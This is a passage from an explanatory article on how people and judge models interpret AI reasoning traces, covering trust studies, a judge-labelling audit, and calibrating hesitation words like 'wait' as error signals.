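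Overall, people judged 60.4% of the answers correctly when they saw the trace and 53.8% when they did not. With about 200 judgements per group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the study does not establish whether traces help or mislead readers.

When people saw arguments for and against the answer instead of the trace, they were just as accurate overall but accepted fewer wrong answers. This may be because the objections were left unresolved. A trace also contains objections, but they are usually dismissed by the end, even when the answer is wrong.

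In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered most for the outcome. Chen and colleagues told them the AI did not have this rating.

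In each round, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. Some saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others watched an edited version of its reasoning appear word by word.

When people had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 81.7% of the time after seeing a long version of the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made them rely more on the AI, even though they knew the AI lacked important information.

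It is less clear how much this harmed their decisions. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning and by 15.0 with the long version. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the reasoning led people to use their own knowledge less. But the reasoning had also slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, which left less room for improvement later and may account for part of the difference.

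The shorter version of the reasoning, with one line of argument, raised agreement to 81.3%, almost as much as the long version, which had three leading to the same recommendation. Going over the decision again, as models often do after "wait", therefore made little difference to whether people followed the advice.

Neither study tested hesitation markers separately. To do that, researchers could show people the same trace with and without "wait" and "hmm", and compare how often they accept right and wrong answers. The rewritten traces in *Aha-Flow Distillation* would suit this test because they keep the corrections but state them plainly.

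### When the reader is another model

Researchers often use language models to label traces because people can't read millions of sentences, but these models can also misread the self-talk. In the audit of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, a small Qwen model's labels showed revisions becoming rarer during reinforcement learning, while the experts' labels showed them becoming more common.

The Qwen model had not seemed especially unreliable on individual sentences. Kou and colleagues measured its agreement with the experts using a score called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

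κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The Qwen model scored 0.64. Another judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored only slightly higher, at 0.71, but revisions rose from 1.5% to 12.9% according to its labels.

The trend reversed because the Qwen model labelled far too many sentences as revisions in the version from before reinforcement learning, but slightly too few in the later one. If it had overcounted by the same amount in both, its labels would still have shown a rise. An overall agreement score can hide this difference, so researchers who compare two versions need human labels for both.

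The experts' figures are also uncertain, since the margin of error for their later figure, 15.9%, runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Kou and colleagues had decided before the audit what result would count against their judge. When the judge failed, they moved the findings that depended on it out of the main part of the paper.

### When a human description still predicts

A reader who says that R1 is "having second thoughts" may correctly predict that it will go back over its work, even if the description is wrong about what happens inside the model. Such predictions are most likely to be right when they are about the text that comes next and the situation resembles ones common in human writing.

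The description is a less reliable guide to whether an answer is wrong or which step produced it. To judge either, the reader needs to know how often this particular model hesitates when it is right and when it is wrong.

In the planted-error test, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 2.9 times as often after a wrong step as after a correct one, once it had been through zero-RL. If the same ratio held for the model's own mistakes, a reader could use it to update the odds that a step is wrong:

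odds after seeing "wait" = 2.9 × odds before

A "wait" raises the chance of an error to only about 3% if one step in 100 is wrong, but to about 59% if one in three is. A "wait" from the same model can therefore mean very little in school arithmetic but be a serious warning on a hard competition problem.

Users who want to learn how well a model's hesitations predict its errors would need to test it on problems with known answers, similar to the ones they care about. They would have to use the same model version, kind of prompt and temperature as they normally do, because these can greatly change how often the model writes "wait". They could then compare how often hesitant and confident-sounding answers were right on problems of similar difficulty, and check the result on new problems.

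This takes a fair amount of data. If about 80% of the hesitant answers are right, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points requires about 250 such answers, since

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) ≈ 0.05

A new version of the model would need a new test. For commercial models that provide only a summary of the reasoning, users could calibrate their reading of the summary instead, but a change to the summariser could also make the results out of date.

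People make similar adjustments for one another without statistics. They learn that one colleague says "um" before almost every sentence, while another says it only when there is a problem, because they often find out later whether the colleague was right. Someone who reads many traces but rarely checks the answers will become familiar with the model's manner without learning how reliable it is.
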